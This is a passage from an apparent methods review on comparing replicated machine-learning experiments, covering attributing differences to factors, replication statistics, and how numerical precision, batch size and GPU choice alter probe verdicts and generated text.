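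For the probe, with method as the first factor, these are −0.04, −0.01 and −0.05. The first two are the single-factor effects. Statisticians call them simple effects, and *Factor Effects in Numerical Simulations* shows that the two fields had been calculating the same thing under different names. Factor separation requires simulating every combination of factors, as Krichak and Alpert (2002) explain, so ten factors would take 1,024 runs. *Sequential Factor Separation for the Analysis of Numerical Model Simulations* (2017) describes an alternative that needs only two runs per factor, but it gives a measure of uncertainty instead of the interactions.

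Factor separation gives different numbers depending on which study you start from. Switching away from fp32 in the original cell lowers the AUROC by only 0.01, but going back to fp32 from the cell with both changes raises it by 0.06, from 0.70 to 0.76. Lunt and colleagues call this a lack of symmetry, because the method's explanation of why the Pliocene was warmer than the pre-industrial period doesn't match its explanation of why the pre-industrial period was colder.

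We can remove this asymmetry by averaging over the possible orders. Precision gets −0.01 in one order and −0.06 in the other, for an average of −0.035. Method gets −0.09 and −0.04, for an average of −0.065. The two shares add up to −0.10, with no separate interaction term. This is the same as adding half of the interaction to each factor's individual effect, which gives −0.01 − 0.025 for precision and −0.04 − 0.025 for method.

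Three factors can be changed in six possible orders. Precision changes first in two of them, second in two (once after each of the other factors), and last in two. The average therefore gives the four measurable effects of precision weights of 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6. Lunt and colleagues showed that for up to four factors, averaging over orders is the same as dividing each interaction equally among the factors involved, and they conjectured that this holds for any number of factors. The conjecture is true because an interaction appears in a sequence of runs only when the last of the factors involved changes, and each of those factors is last equally often across all the orders.

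In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to determine what each player in a cooperative game should expect to receive. Economists use it for the same reason as climate scientists. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because the usual ways of dividing an economic outcome among its causes often depend on the order in which the analyst removes the causes.

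Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that four axioms are enough to single out the Shapley value. Applied to two studies, the first axiom requires the factors' shares to add up to the combined difference. Second, factors with interchangeable roles must get equal shares. Third, a factor that never changes the result must get nothing. The fourth, additivity, requires a factor's share of the sum of two metrics to equal the sum of its shares of the two metrics.

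These requirements are sensible for dividing a payment among players, but they add no information about how bf16 affects a probe beyond what the four cells already contain. The interaction of −0.05 appears only when both factors change, so no further experiment on these two factors could show that half of it belongs to precision. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom. Someone could instead divide the interaction in proportion to the single-factor effects, four parts to method and one to precision.

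| Way of dividing −0.10 | Method | Precision | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change precision first | −0.09 | −0.01 | – |
| Change method first | −0.04 | −0.06 | – |
| Factor separation from the original cell | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Average over orders (Shapley value) | −0.065 | −0.035 | – |
| Interaction in proportion to the single-factor effects | −0.08 | −0.02 | – |

The proportional rule fails when both single-factor effects are zero, as in the bf16 arithmetic example, because there are no proportions to use. Lunt and colleagues had a related problem when they divided a leftover term in proportion to signed effects. At a few points on the map, the effects nearly cancelled and the shares became enormous. Using the effects' absolute sizes worked better, and they recommend either that version or the average over orders for assigning the whole change to individual factors.

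The average over orders is useful for summarising why two studies differ when you have no reason to favour one order. It is less useful for predicting the loss from using bf16. A user of the original method would lose 0.01 and a user of the new method would lose 0.06, so the average of 0.035 is wrong for both.

The choice of rule matters more when the interactions are larger. When Lunt and colleagues applied three rules to an earlier three-factor simulation of the Pliocene, the global average contribution of each factor differed by less than 10% between rules, because the interactions were fairly small. The interactions were largest in the North Atlantic, probably because all three factors affect the edge of the sea ice there.

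## What does the replication statistic itself add or hide?

Even when two studies differ in only one respect, the statistic that compares them affects how large the difference looks. *The Quantification of Replicability*, a 2026 framework paper, notes that each existing way of assessing replicability captures only part of the information. In this invented example, three probes score the same four statements and flag a statement as false if its score is above 0.5.

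| Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Probes A and C have the same mean score but disagree about every statement, because a difference in means hides changes that cancel out. Probes A and B disagree about statement 2, but their correlation is 1 because B's scores are always 0.15 higher, and a correlation hides a constant shift.

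Cancellation is common in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, gpt-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points. But the average absolute change per question was 4.3 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 19.7 points.

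Absolute changes need a correction for noise, because random increases and decreases both add to them instead of cancelling out. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and we sample 20 answers in each of two identical conditions, the success rates will differ by about 13 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling answers from the runs without made-up words, then subtracted it to get the figures above.

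AUROC also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) shifted all of a simulated probe's scores this way. The AUROC stayed at 0.804, while accuracy at the original threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the probe's signal instead, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Regressing the new scores on the old ones helps distinguish a shift from a weaker signal, because a pure shift leaves the slope at 1.

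### How noise caps a correlation

Noise in either study pulls the correlation between them towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. How far depends on each measurement's reliability, the share of its variance across items that would reappear if we repeated it. If the items' true values have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Spearman worked out the effect in 1904:

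expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two studies that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, should correlate at about 0.8. If the true correlation between what they measure is 0.9, we should expect an observed correlation of 0.72. The observed correlation can exceed 0.8 by chance in a small sample. It can also do so if the studies share noise, for example because both teams used the same training seed, since these calculations assume independent errors.

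Averaging repeated runs raises the cap. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of *K* runs has reliability *K*ρ / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ), so averaging four runs raises reliability from 0.8 to 0.94. Researchers who compare AI models with brain recordings use the same idea to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect model could reach. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes one method, which splits the repeated recordings into two halves and correlates the halves' averages. If that correlation is 0.6, the full set has reliability 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. The ceiling is the square root of this, 0.87, because only the recordings are noisy.

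Running Spearman's formula backwards, by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B), can produce impossible correlations. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two scores for how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn: the size of its error early in training, and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. They calculated the correlation within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, using two training seeds. The corrected correlation was larger than 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and in one it was about 24,000.

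Correcting a correlation for unreliability can go wrong because it divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. An observed correlation of 0.1 and two estimated reliabilities of 0.01 would give a "corrected" correlation of 10. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds.

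Their own procedure first tests whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero. If either test fails, it returns the original correlation, labelled DECLINED. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds on the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. In simulations with 50 items, three runs and a reliability of 0.2, it left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. In simulations with 500 items, it did so only 12% of the time and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

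The procedure raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88 when applied to all 50,000 training images, with the two difficulty scores taken from different seeds. The separate seeds mattered because the scores' errors had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the corrected value by 0.15.

### When averaging hides a reversal

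Li and Ni also set rules for deciding which of two models is more accurate. They average over settings that a reported result doesn't name, such as the wording of the instructions, but keep named settings separate. For example, "two-shot accuracy" names the number of solved examples in the prompt. They calculate a confidence interval for the accuracy gap between the models in each named setting, and make the intervals wide enough that those on a benchmark should all contain the true gaps 95% of the time.

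| Verdict | Condition | Pairs of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERTIFIED | Every interval excludes zero, with the same model ahead | 221 |
| PROTOCOL-DEPENDENT | Every interval excludes zero, but the leader changes | 16 |
| REFUSED | At least one interval contains zero | 33 |

A refusal means the data don't establish a winner in every setting, and isn't evidence of a tie. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no solved examples and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Averaging in this way produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 pairs whose order reversed.

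Even the number of examples was confounded with their format, which accounted for most of the apparent effect of adding examples. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of inside the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89.

### What counts as a high cosine similarity?

A cosine similarity of 0.6 might be high for one kind of direction and low for another. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model, using separate groups of speakers. The two groups' directions for anger had a similarity of 0.65, but the direction for anger from one group and the direction for surprise from the other had a similarity of 0.60. A replication that reported 0.60 for anger could therefore have found a direction for surprise.

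Varshney gives a formula for how much two directions should agree if the only difference is which examples each team happened to use. Split *n* examples per class into two halves, and calculate the difference of class means in each half. The expected similarity is

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

Here *d* is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the true class means divided by the standard deviation of the activations in each dimension. (This ρ is unrelated to reliability.) At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, *d* is 1,536 and ρ is 61.3. The expected similarity is 0.994 with 256 examples per class (κ = 627) and 0.982 with 89.

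Varshney applied this to a published similarity of 0.996 between a model's "refusal direction" before and after quantization. The refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The original paper didn't report *n*. Depending on *n* and on how ρ carries over to the larger model, the similarity from resampling alone could be from 0.958 to 0.998, so Varshney argues that 0.996 doesn't show that the direction survived quantization.

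But that range applies to directions computed from different examples. If both directions came from the same prompts, they would share most of their sampling noise, and the similarity for an unchanged direction should be much closer to 1. In Varshney's own test on the same prompts, 8-bit quantization gave a similarity of 0.9999, while directions from two halves of the prompts had a similarity of only 0.983. So with shared prompts, 0.996 could reflect a real change. A noise floor is useful only if its reruns vary the same things that varied by chance between the studies.

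With 4-bit quantization, the similarity fell to 0.965. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had a similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. The drop was larger than different prompts would typically produce, which is good evidence that the direction had changed.

Directions from separately trained networks also may not be directly comparable, because the same entry in two activation vectors may not represent the same thing. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.003 between entries in the same position across three image networks trained from different seeds. The correlation rose to 0.813 after they rotated the networks' activations into a common coordinate system, using separate images to find the rotation.

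### Overlap between lists of top components

Researchers often compare the ten most important components in each study using Jaccard overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight items have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Jaccard overlap ignores everything below the cut-off, and near-ties can make it misleading. Suppose that ten of a model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) are almost equally important and far ahead of the rest. If two studies compare only their top five heads, noise could put five of the ten on one list and the remaining five on the other. The overlap would then be zero, even though both studies ranked the same ten heads highest.

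Tied scores can also inflate the overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found an overlap of 0.666 between the top ten heads of two versions of a model. But many heads had identical scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. For connections between components, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random lists.

Even a full ranking can hide a change of sign if it ranks heads by absolute size. Suppose three heads have importance scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 in one study and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in another. The rank correlation between the absolute scores is 1, although the second head went from hurting performance to helping it. With the signs kept, the correlation is 0.5. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which studied how instruction tuning changes a model's circuits, reported rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 for absolute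 scores in three model families, and 0.65 to 0.84 for signed scores.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

Two probes that each flag 5% of statements, with no relation between their choices, will agree on 90.5% of statements: 90.25% that neither flags and 0.25% that both do. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the probes agreed on 92% of statements, kappa would be only 0.16. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of how AI systems from different providers fail, raw agreement was 95.1% but kappa was 0.29, because one category was so common that chance alone would give 93.0% agreement. Kappa also depends on an estimate of chance agreement, which nobody observes directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that this estimate comes from a model of how people or programs would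 assign labels without any real agreement, and that different models give different coefficients. Readers can do the calculation themselves if they have the agreement rate and the number of items each study flagged.

### Replaying the same computation twice

An agreement rate also needs a noise floor, and *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows how much this can matter. To find out which token made a model's answer right or wrong, some researchers cut the answer off at a chosen token, have the model finish it several times with that token and several times with an alternative, and take the difference in success rates as the token's "credit". To restart the model partway through, they usually feed the preceding text back in, assuming this restores the model's earlier state.

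Matteson tested this assumption on maths word problems, at tokens where the model had been close to choosing something else. There were three passes, all with the same random seeds:

1. The first pass resumed from the internal state that the software had saved while generating the answer.
2. The second repeated the first, with nothing deliberately changed.
3. The third cleared the saved state and recomputed it from the text.

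Matteson then counted how often the credit changed sign compared with the first pass, treating zero as a separate sign. The count covered only tokens with nonzero credit in at least one pass. The last two columns give the Jaccard overlap with the first pass's list of "critical" tokens, those with an absolute credit of at least 0.5.

| Model and setting | Sign changed, identical replay | Sign changed, text re-fed | Overlap, identical replay | Overlap, text re-fed |
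| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 continuations | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no random sampling | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
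| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant software | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Re-feeding does not explain all of the 33.8% in the first row, because an identical replay in the second pass changed 15.1% of the estimates. The excess over this noise floor was 18.7 points. Across the six ordinary configurations, the noise floor was 9% to 23% and the excess was 14 to 28 points. The excess falls to 7 to 21 points if we count only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass.

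Most of the changes were to or from zero. In the first row, credit switched between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases with re-feeding and 1.1% with identical replay. The average change was close to zero, so a study that averages over many tokens would be largely unaffected, but one that picks out individual critical tokens would often pick different ones.

The software processes requests in batches, and the rounding errors for one request can depend on the others in its batch. The last row shows that this dependence caused the disagreement. When Matteson removed the dependence by switching to batch-invariant calculations, all three passes matched exactly on all 395 tokens tested.

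Matteson's design still doesn't separate two causes. Re-feeding the text recomputes the saved state and also changes how the software groups the requests, and no run changed only one of these. Matteson also didn't re-feed the text twice, so we don't know how much two re-fed passes would disagree.

### From small differences to opposite verdicts

Many projects reduce each comparison to "replicated" or "not replicated". *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims and judged success in thirteen ways, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

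One common rule counts a replication as successful if the new result is statistically significant in the same direction as the original. Suppose one study finds that a new probe improves AUROC by 0.05 and another finds 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02. The first result is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.028. Gelman and Stern (2006) point out that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant.

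Identical experiments can also differ in whether their results are significant. Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering*, simulated experiments on two programming methods whose true effects differed by 0.8 standard deviations. With 20 developers per group, such an experiment has about a 69% chance of a significant result, so in 43% of pairs, one result will be significant and the other will not. Santos and colleagues recommend pooling the estimates in a meta-analysis instead of comparing whether each result is significant.

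When laboratories differ slightly, a significance test can exaggerate the difference. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, modelled laboratories that try to deliver the same stimulus but vary a little in its strength. In a typical laboratory, 84% of people respond. Each laboratory tests 100 people and declares success if at least 59 respond. A laboratory with a true response rate of 69% will succeed about 99% of the time, while one with a rate of 50% will succeed about 4% of the time.

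On a scale from 0, where all laboratories have the same rate, to 1, where every rate is either 0 or 100%, the variation between laboratories was 0.102 for response rates and 0.713 for the chances of passing the test. On average, about 94% of laboratories in this example still succeed, but for the rest the test turns moderate differences in response rate into near-certain failure.

If each laboratory reports only one verdict, the verdicts alone can't show whether laboratories differ in their chance of success. Suppose we pick laboratories at random and get one verdict from each. We'd expect the same results if every laboratory had a 60% chance of success as we would if 60% of laboratories always succeeded and the rest always failed. To tell these cases apart, we'd need some laboratories to run the experiment at least twice.

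Buzbas and Devezer go further and argue that replication rates can't reliably distinguish results that usually replicate from results that usually don't. Their argument depends on a model in which all replications of a result share one randomly drawn success rate, so adding more replications doesn't average out the randomness in that rate. They acknowledge that real replication projects don't work this way. If each laboratory has its own independent rate, adding laboratories improves the estimate of the average rate.

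Buzbas and Devezer's reanalysis of *Many Labs 4*, in which 17 laboratories repeated a study of how thinking about death affects people's views, probably also overstates the variation between laboratories. Only one laboratory replicated the original finding. The estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.25, which Buzbas and Devezer treated as real differences, though they acknowledged that the estimates were noisy. With about 93 participants per laboratory, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21, or roughly two-thirds of the variance.

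## How much can numerical precision and hardware change by themselves?

Several studies have changed a model's number format, batch size or GPU while keeping most other things the same. The measured effects range from no change to a model that produces no usable numbers.

### Why the same sum can have two answers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more mantissa bits give it smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers.

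| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 1,024 | Largest number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | about 3 × 10^38 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | 8 | about 3 × 10^38 |

Because of rounding, the order of addition can affect the result. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256 under the standard rule. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if we add the two 1s together first, we get 256 + 2 = 258, which bf16 can store exactly.

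Each entry of an activation depends on sums of thousands of products. A GPU uses a program called a kernel to split such a sum among many processors and then combine their partial sums. In many kernels, the split depends on the shape of the batch, including how many inputs the GPU processes together. The same sentence can therefore get slightly different activations in a batch of 4 and a batch of 16. Another GPU may use other kernels, which add in a different order. GPUs often keep running totals in fp32, so the errors are usually much smaller than in the example above, but the GPU still rounds the results to 16 bits when it stores them.

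A calculation has *batch invariance* if an input's result doesn't depend on which or how many other inputs the GPU processes with it. Khatri credits He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) with identifying the lack of this property as the main reason language model services give varying answers even with random sampling turned off. The usual "deterministic" software settings make the same batch give the same result every time, but an input's result can still change if the batch does. A team that reruns its own cell with these settings may therefore find a noise floor of zero, even though another team with another batch size would get different numbers.

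### From rounding to different text

To generate text, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so rounding matters only if it changes which token that is. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. The leading token loses its place if, for some rival token:

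change in the rival's logit − change in the leader's logit > the leader's original lead

Suppose the top two logits are 12.30 and 12.28 in one numerical format. If another format lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.02, they become 12.29 and 12.30, and the model writes a different word. Raising both by 0.50 would have left their order unchanged. After one different word, the rest of the text can change too, because the model's earlier output is part of the input for each new word.

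Du and colleagues had TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model, answer 100 maths word problems in bf16 and in fp16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, but 59 of the 100 answers differed between the formats.

They then traced the difference layer by layer. For the first generated token, the distance between the two formats' activations grew roughly steadily, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last of the 22 layers. Even there, the activations were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. The final step, which turns the last activation into logits, increased the distance to 4.63. Spread over 32,000 tokens, the typical change was 0.026 per logit. The leading token was ahead by 0.70 on average, and the first token never changed.

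| TinyLlama, bf16 against fp16 | Answers that diverged | Answers that agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between activations, last layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Distance between logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Lead of the top token | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The answers that diverged had no more rounding error than the ones that agreed. The diverging answers had a near-tie between the top two tokens, and in 30 of the 59 cases their logits were exactly equal in bf16. The difference in logit gaps between the two groups is partly due to the measurement, because Du and colleagues measured the diverging answers at the token where they split. The similar size of the activation differences is more informative, since it shows that we can't tell from that size whether the text will change.

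Du and colleagues also tested where in the model the rounding that changes a token happens. For the 34 changed tokens that they could reproduce in a single step, they copied the fp16 activation at one layer into a bf16 run and let the rest of the run continue in bf16. Copying at a layer before the last restored the fp16 token about 36% of the time, compared with 65% at the last layer and 71% after the final normalisation step. So two studies could find almost identical activations halfway through a model and still get different answers from it.

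### One probe, nine configurations

The most direct evidence on probes comes from Khatri, who ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in nine configurations each, combining batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 with fp32, bf16 and fp16 precision. Khatri saved activations at four depths for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. They were logistic regressions or neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. Of the 864 probes, 768 remained after Khatri excluded Gemma in fp16, where the model broke down.

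In bf16, changing only the batch size moved the prompt activations by 1.3% of their length for Llama and 1.0% for Qwen. In fp16, the same change moved them by 0.17% and 0.13%. The bf16 shifts are about eight times larger, as we would expect, since fp16 has three more mantissa bits and 2³ = 8.

Khatri also tested whether larger batches push the activations steadily in one direction. Let d(4, 8) be the average distance between the activations of the same input at batch sizes 4 and 8. Under steady drift, the distances would add up:

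d(4, 16) = d(4, 8) + d(8, 16)

If each batch size instead adds its own unrelated rounding error of about the same size, every pair of runs differs by two such errors, and all three distances should be about equal. For example, if the errors are perpendicular and each has length 1, each distance is √2, or about 1.4. Drift would predict 2.8 for the longest. In all 224 sets of 16-bit runs, equal distances fitted better than drift. At the prompt, the equal-distance prediction was off by a median of 1.5%, compared with 50% for drift.

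A replicator who can't match the original batch size of 4 therefore gains nothing by choosing 8 over 16. Khatri describes each batch size as an independent draw of rounding noise, but rerunning the same batch with deterministic settings repeats the draw, so averaging reruns won't remove the noise. The test can't rule out a fixed shift for each batch size, as long as the shifts point in unrelated directions. If such shifts exist, they didn't consistently hurt the probes, since changing the configuration lowered a probe's accuracy at the prompt in 178 cases and raised it in 187.

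Khatri counted changed verdicts by comparing the same probe's output on the same example in every pair of runs. The middle columns separate examples where the two runs generated the same tokens at every recorded position from examples where they didn't.

| Position the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all examples | Generated text matched | Generated text diverged | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
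| End of prompt | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At token 20, about nine times as many verdicts changed as the accuracy suggests, because most of the changes cancelled out.

Most of the instability came from differences in the generated text. In bf16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of examples. At token 20, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of examples, so a probe applied there may be reading different words in each run. Where the text matched, the probe's classification changed about as rarely at token 20 as at token 5.

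Examples with diverging text may have been slightly harder to classify, but the difference is far too small to explain the 12.87% at token 20. In the first row of the table, the verdicts in both runs are based on the same prompt, and the examples are split only by what happened later. Verdicts differed between runs for 0.11% of the examples whose text would diverge, against 0.07% of the others.

The 2.76% averages very different comparisons. When only the batch size changed, the share of changed verdicts at token 20 was 3.6% in bf16, 0.6% in fp16 and zero in fp32. Once the text had diverged, that share was 12.5% to 15.8% for every kind of change. The number format and batch size mainly determined how often the text diverged, and a different mix of runs would have given a different average.

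### Two GPUs in one comparison

The two 8B models ran in fp32 on an A100 and in 16 bits on an L4, so their precision and GPU changed together. Gemma is the only model for which we can separate precision from hardware, because it always ran on the L4.

For Gemma, switching from fp32 to bf16 moved the prompt activations by 0.44% of their length, and changing the batch size within bf16 moved them by 0.49%. So if a team compared an fp32 run with a bf16 run at another batch size, it couldn't attribute the whole difference to the format. The 8B models show the same pattern, but the GPU also changed in those comparisons. The only clean evidence is therefore from Gemma, where the batch size effect was 11% larger than the format effect.

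The same confound affects a result about fp32. On the A100, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were bit-identical at every batch size. On the L4, Gemma's prompt activations were never bit-identical, although they differed by only about 5 parts in 10 million. The model and the GPU both changed, so we don't know which was responsible.

Probe accuracy changed less, on average, when a change of format also involved a switch of GPU. At the prompt, the average change was 0.06 points on one GPU and 0.03 points across two. At the generated tokens, it was 0.38 and 0.27 points. These differences don't isolate the effect of the GPU, because every one-GPU comparison involved bf16, while about half of the two-GPU comparisons were between fp32 and fp16, which is less noisy than bf16. Khatri therefore doesn't subtract one average from the other. Running the 8B models in bf16 on the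 A100 as well would have supplied the missing combination.

### When the measurement is a graded answer

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found much larger differences between formats. They studied whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. A model answers a trivia question, the user objects, and the model replies again. Another language model then labels the second reply as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear.

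Before the main experiment, they compared the labels from 16-bit runs with those from fp32 runs. The bf16 labels matched in 88.4% of episodes and the fp16 labels in 89.6%. Both were below the 95% minimum they had set in advance, so they ran everything in fp32.

These figures don't contradict Khatri's 0.076%, because the measurements are so different. A probe at the end of a prompt reads the same text in both runs and compares one score with a threshold. An episode label depends on the model's first answer, a second reply of up to 150 tokens, and how the judge reads that reply. A near-tie anywhere in the conversation can change the text, and a small change in the text might change the label.

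Aamir and Bin Adil attribute the changed labels to "the arithmetic alone", but they don't report a second fp32 run with a second round of grading, so we don't know how many labels would change at the same precision. Some of the disagreement could come from the judge, which matched a human annotator on only 81% of 200 sampled episodes. fp16 also did barely better than bf16, even though it rounds eight times more finely. Inconsistent grading could explain this, because it would affect both formats equally. The length of the replies could also explain it, if most of them contained a near-tie between tokens that was close enough for either format to change the result.

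With 88.4% agreement, a rate calculated from the labels could change by at most 11.6 percentage points, and label changes in opposite directions would cancel, as they did for Khatri's probes. Aamir and Bin Adil's main result was that removing a direction from one model's activations made it abandon correct answers 4.8 percentage points less often. Comparing a bf16 run with an fp32 run could distort an effect of that size, but we can't determine by how much from the label agreement.

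Even among graded answers, the effect of the format varies with the task. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B solve maths problems in bf16 and fp16. Nine of 100 answers were correct only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so accuracy was similar, at 27% in bf16 and 28% in fp16. Answers to programming problems can differ in details such as variable names and still do the same thing. On these problems, the model's programs had identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time but the same test outcome 97.6% of the time.

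Accuracy doesn't always stay this stable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They found that batch size, the number and type of GPUs, and the choice between bf16 and fp32 could all change benchmark accuracy, even with greedy decoding.

Software can change results even when the numerical format stays the same. Aamir and Bin Adil generated ordinary text with one program and ran their interventions in another that gives access to the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B in fp32, the output got stuck in repetition in 13% of episodes in the second program, but in under 1% in the first with the same weights. Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this problem. They therefore never compared an intervention in one program with a baseline in the other. By contrast,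 when they computed a direction on a CPU and again on a GPU, the cosine similarity between the two was 1.0000. They ran that check in fp32, their working format, so it doesn't show how the direction would change in bf16.

### When a format breaks a model

For some models, a change of numerical format makes predictions much worse. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, evaluated the small language model Pythia-70M on Wikipedia text. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, was 4.55 in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. This means the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 800.

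The cause was a large offset shared by the model's logits. Their median was 1,061, while the top two typically differed by only 0.73. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predictions in exact arithmetic, and fp32 is precise enough that the offset does no harm. But near 1,000, neighbouring bf16 numbers are several units apart, so rounding erases most of the differences between the logits of the most likely tokens. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 points of the 2.1-point increase to computing the logits and the other 0.4 to attention.

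They also ran the model with its weights rounded to bf16 but the arithmetic in fp32, and the loss was 4.56. "bf16" can refer to two separate changes. Rounding the weights added 0.01 to the loss, and also switching the arithmetic to bf16 added the remaining 2.12.

Rounding the weights does affect other measurements. Du and colleagues stored TinyLlama's weights in bf16 for one run and fp16 for another, and 12 of 100 answers differed even though both runs did the arithmetic in fp32. Matching text exactly is a much stricter test than matching average loss, so the two results are compatible. A paper that says only that it "used bf16" doesn't specify whether it used bf16 to store the weights, to do the arithmetic, or both.

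Gemma-3-4B has the opposite problem. It works in bf16, but its activations exceed 65,504, the largest number fp16 can store. In Khatri's fp16 runs, every logit and every activation at the three deeper layers came out as "not a number". For Llama and Qwen, fp16 stayed closer to fp32 than bf16 did, because it keeps more digits, but choosing fp16 for Gemma on that basis would have left no usable activations at those layers.

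### Is there a precision effect to subtract?

We can't look up the effect of bf16 and subtract it from the gap between two studies. These are the results of switching from fp32 to bf16 in the experiments above. In Khatri's rows, the GPU also changed for two of the three models.

| Source | What was measured | Difference between fp32 and bf16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khatri | Probe verdicts at the end of the prompt | 0.12% changed |
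| Khatri | Probe verdicts at token 20 | 4.4% changed |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Labels of graded replies | 11.6% changed |
| Khatri | The 20th generated token | 31.7% changed |
| Salishev and colleagues | Accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier | 0.03 points higher in bf16 |
| Salishev and colleagues | Loss of Pythia-70M | 2.13 higher in bf16 |

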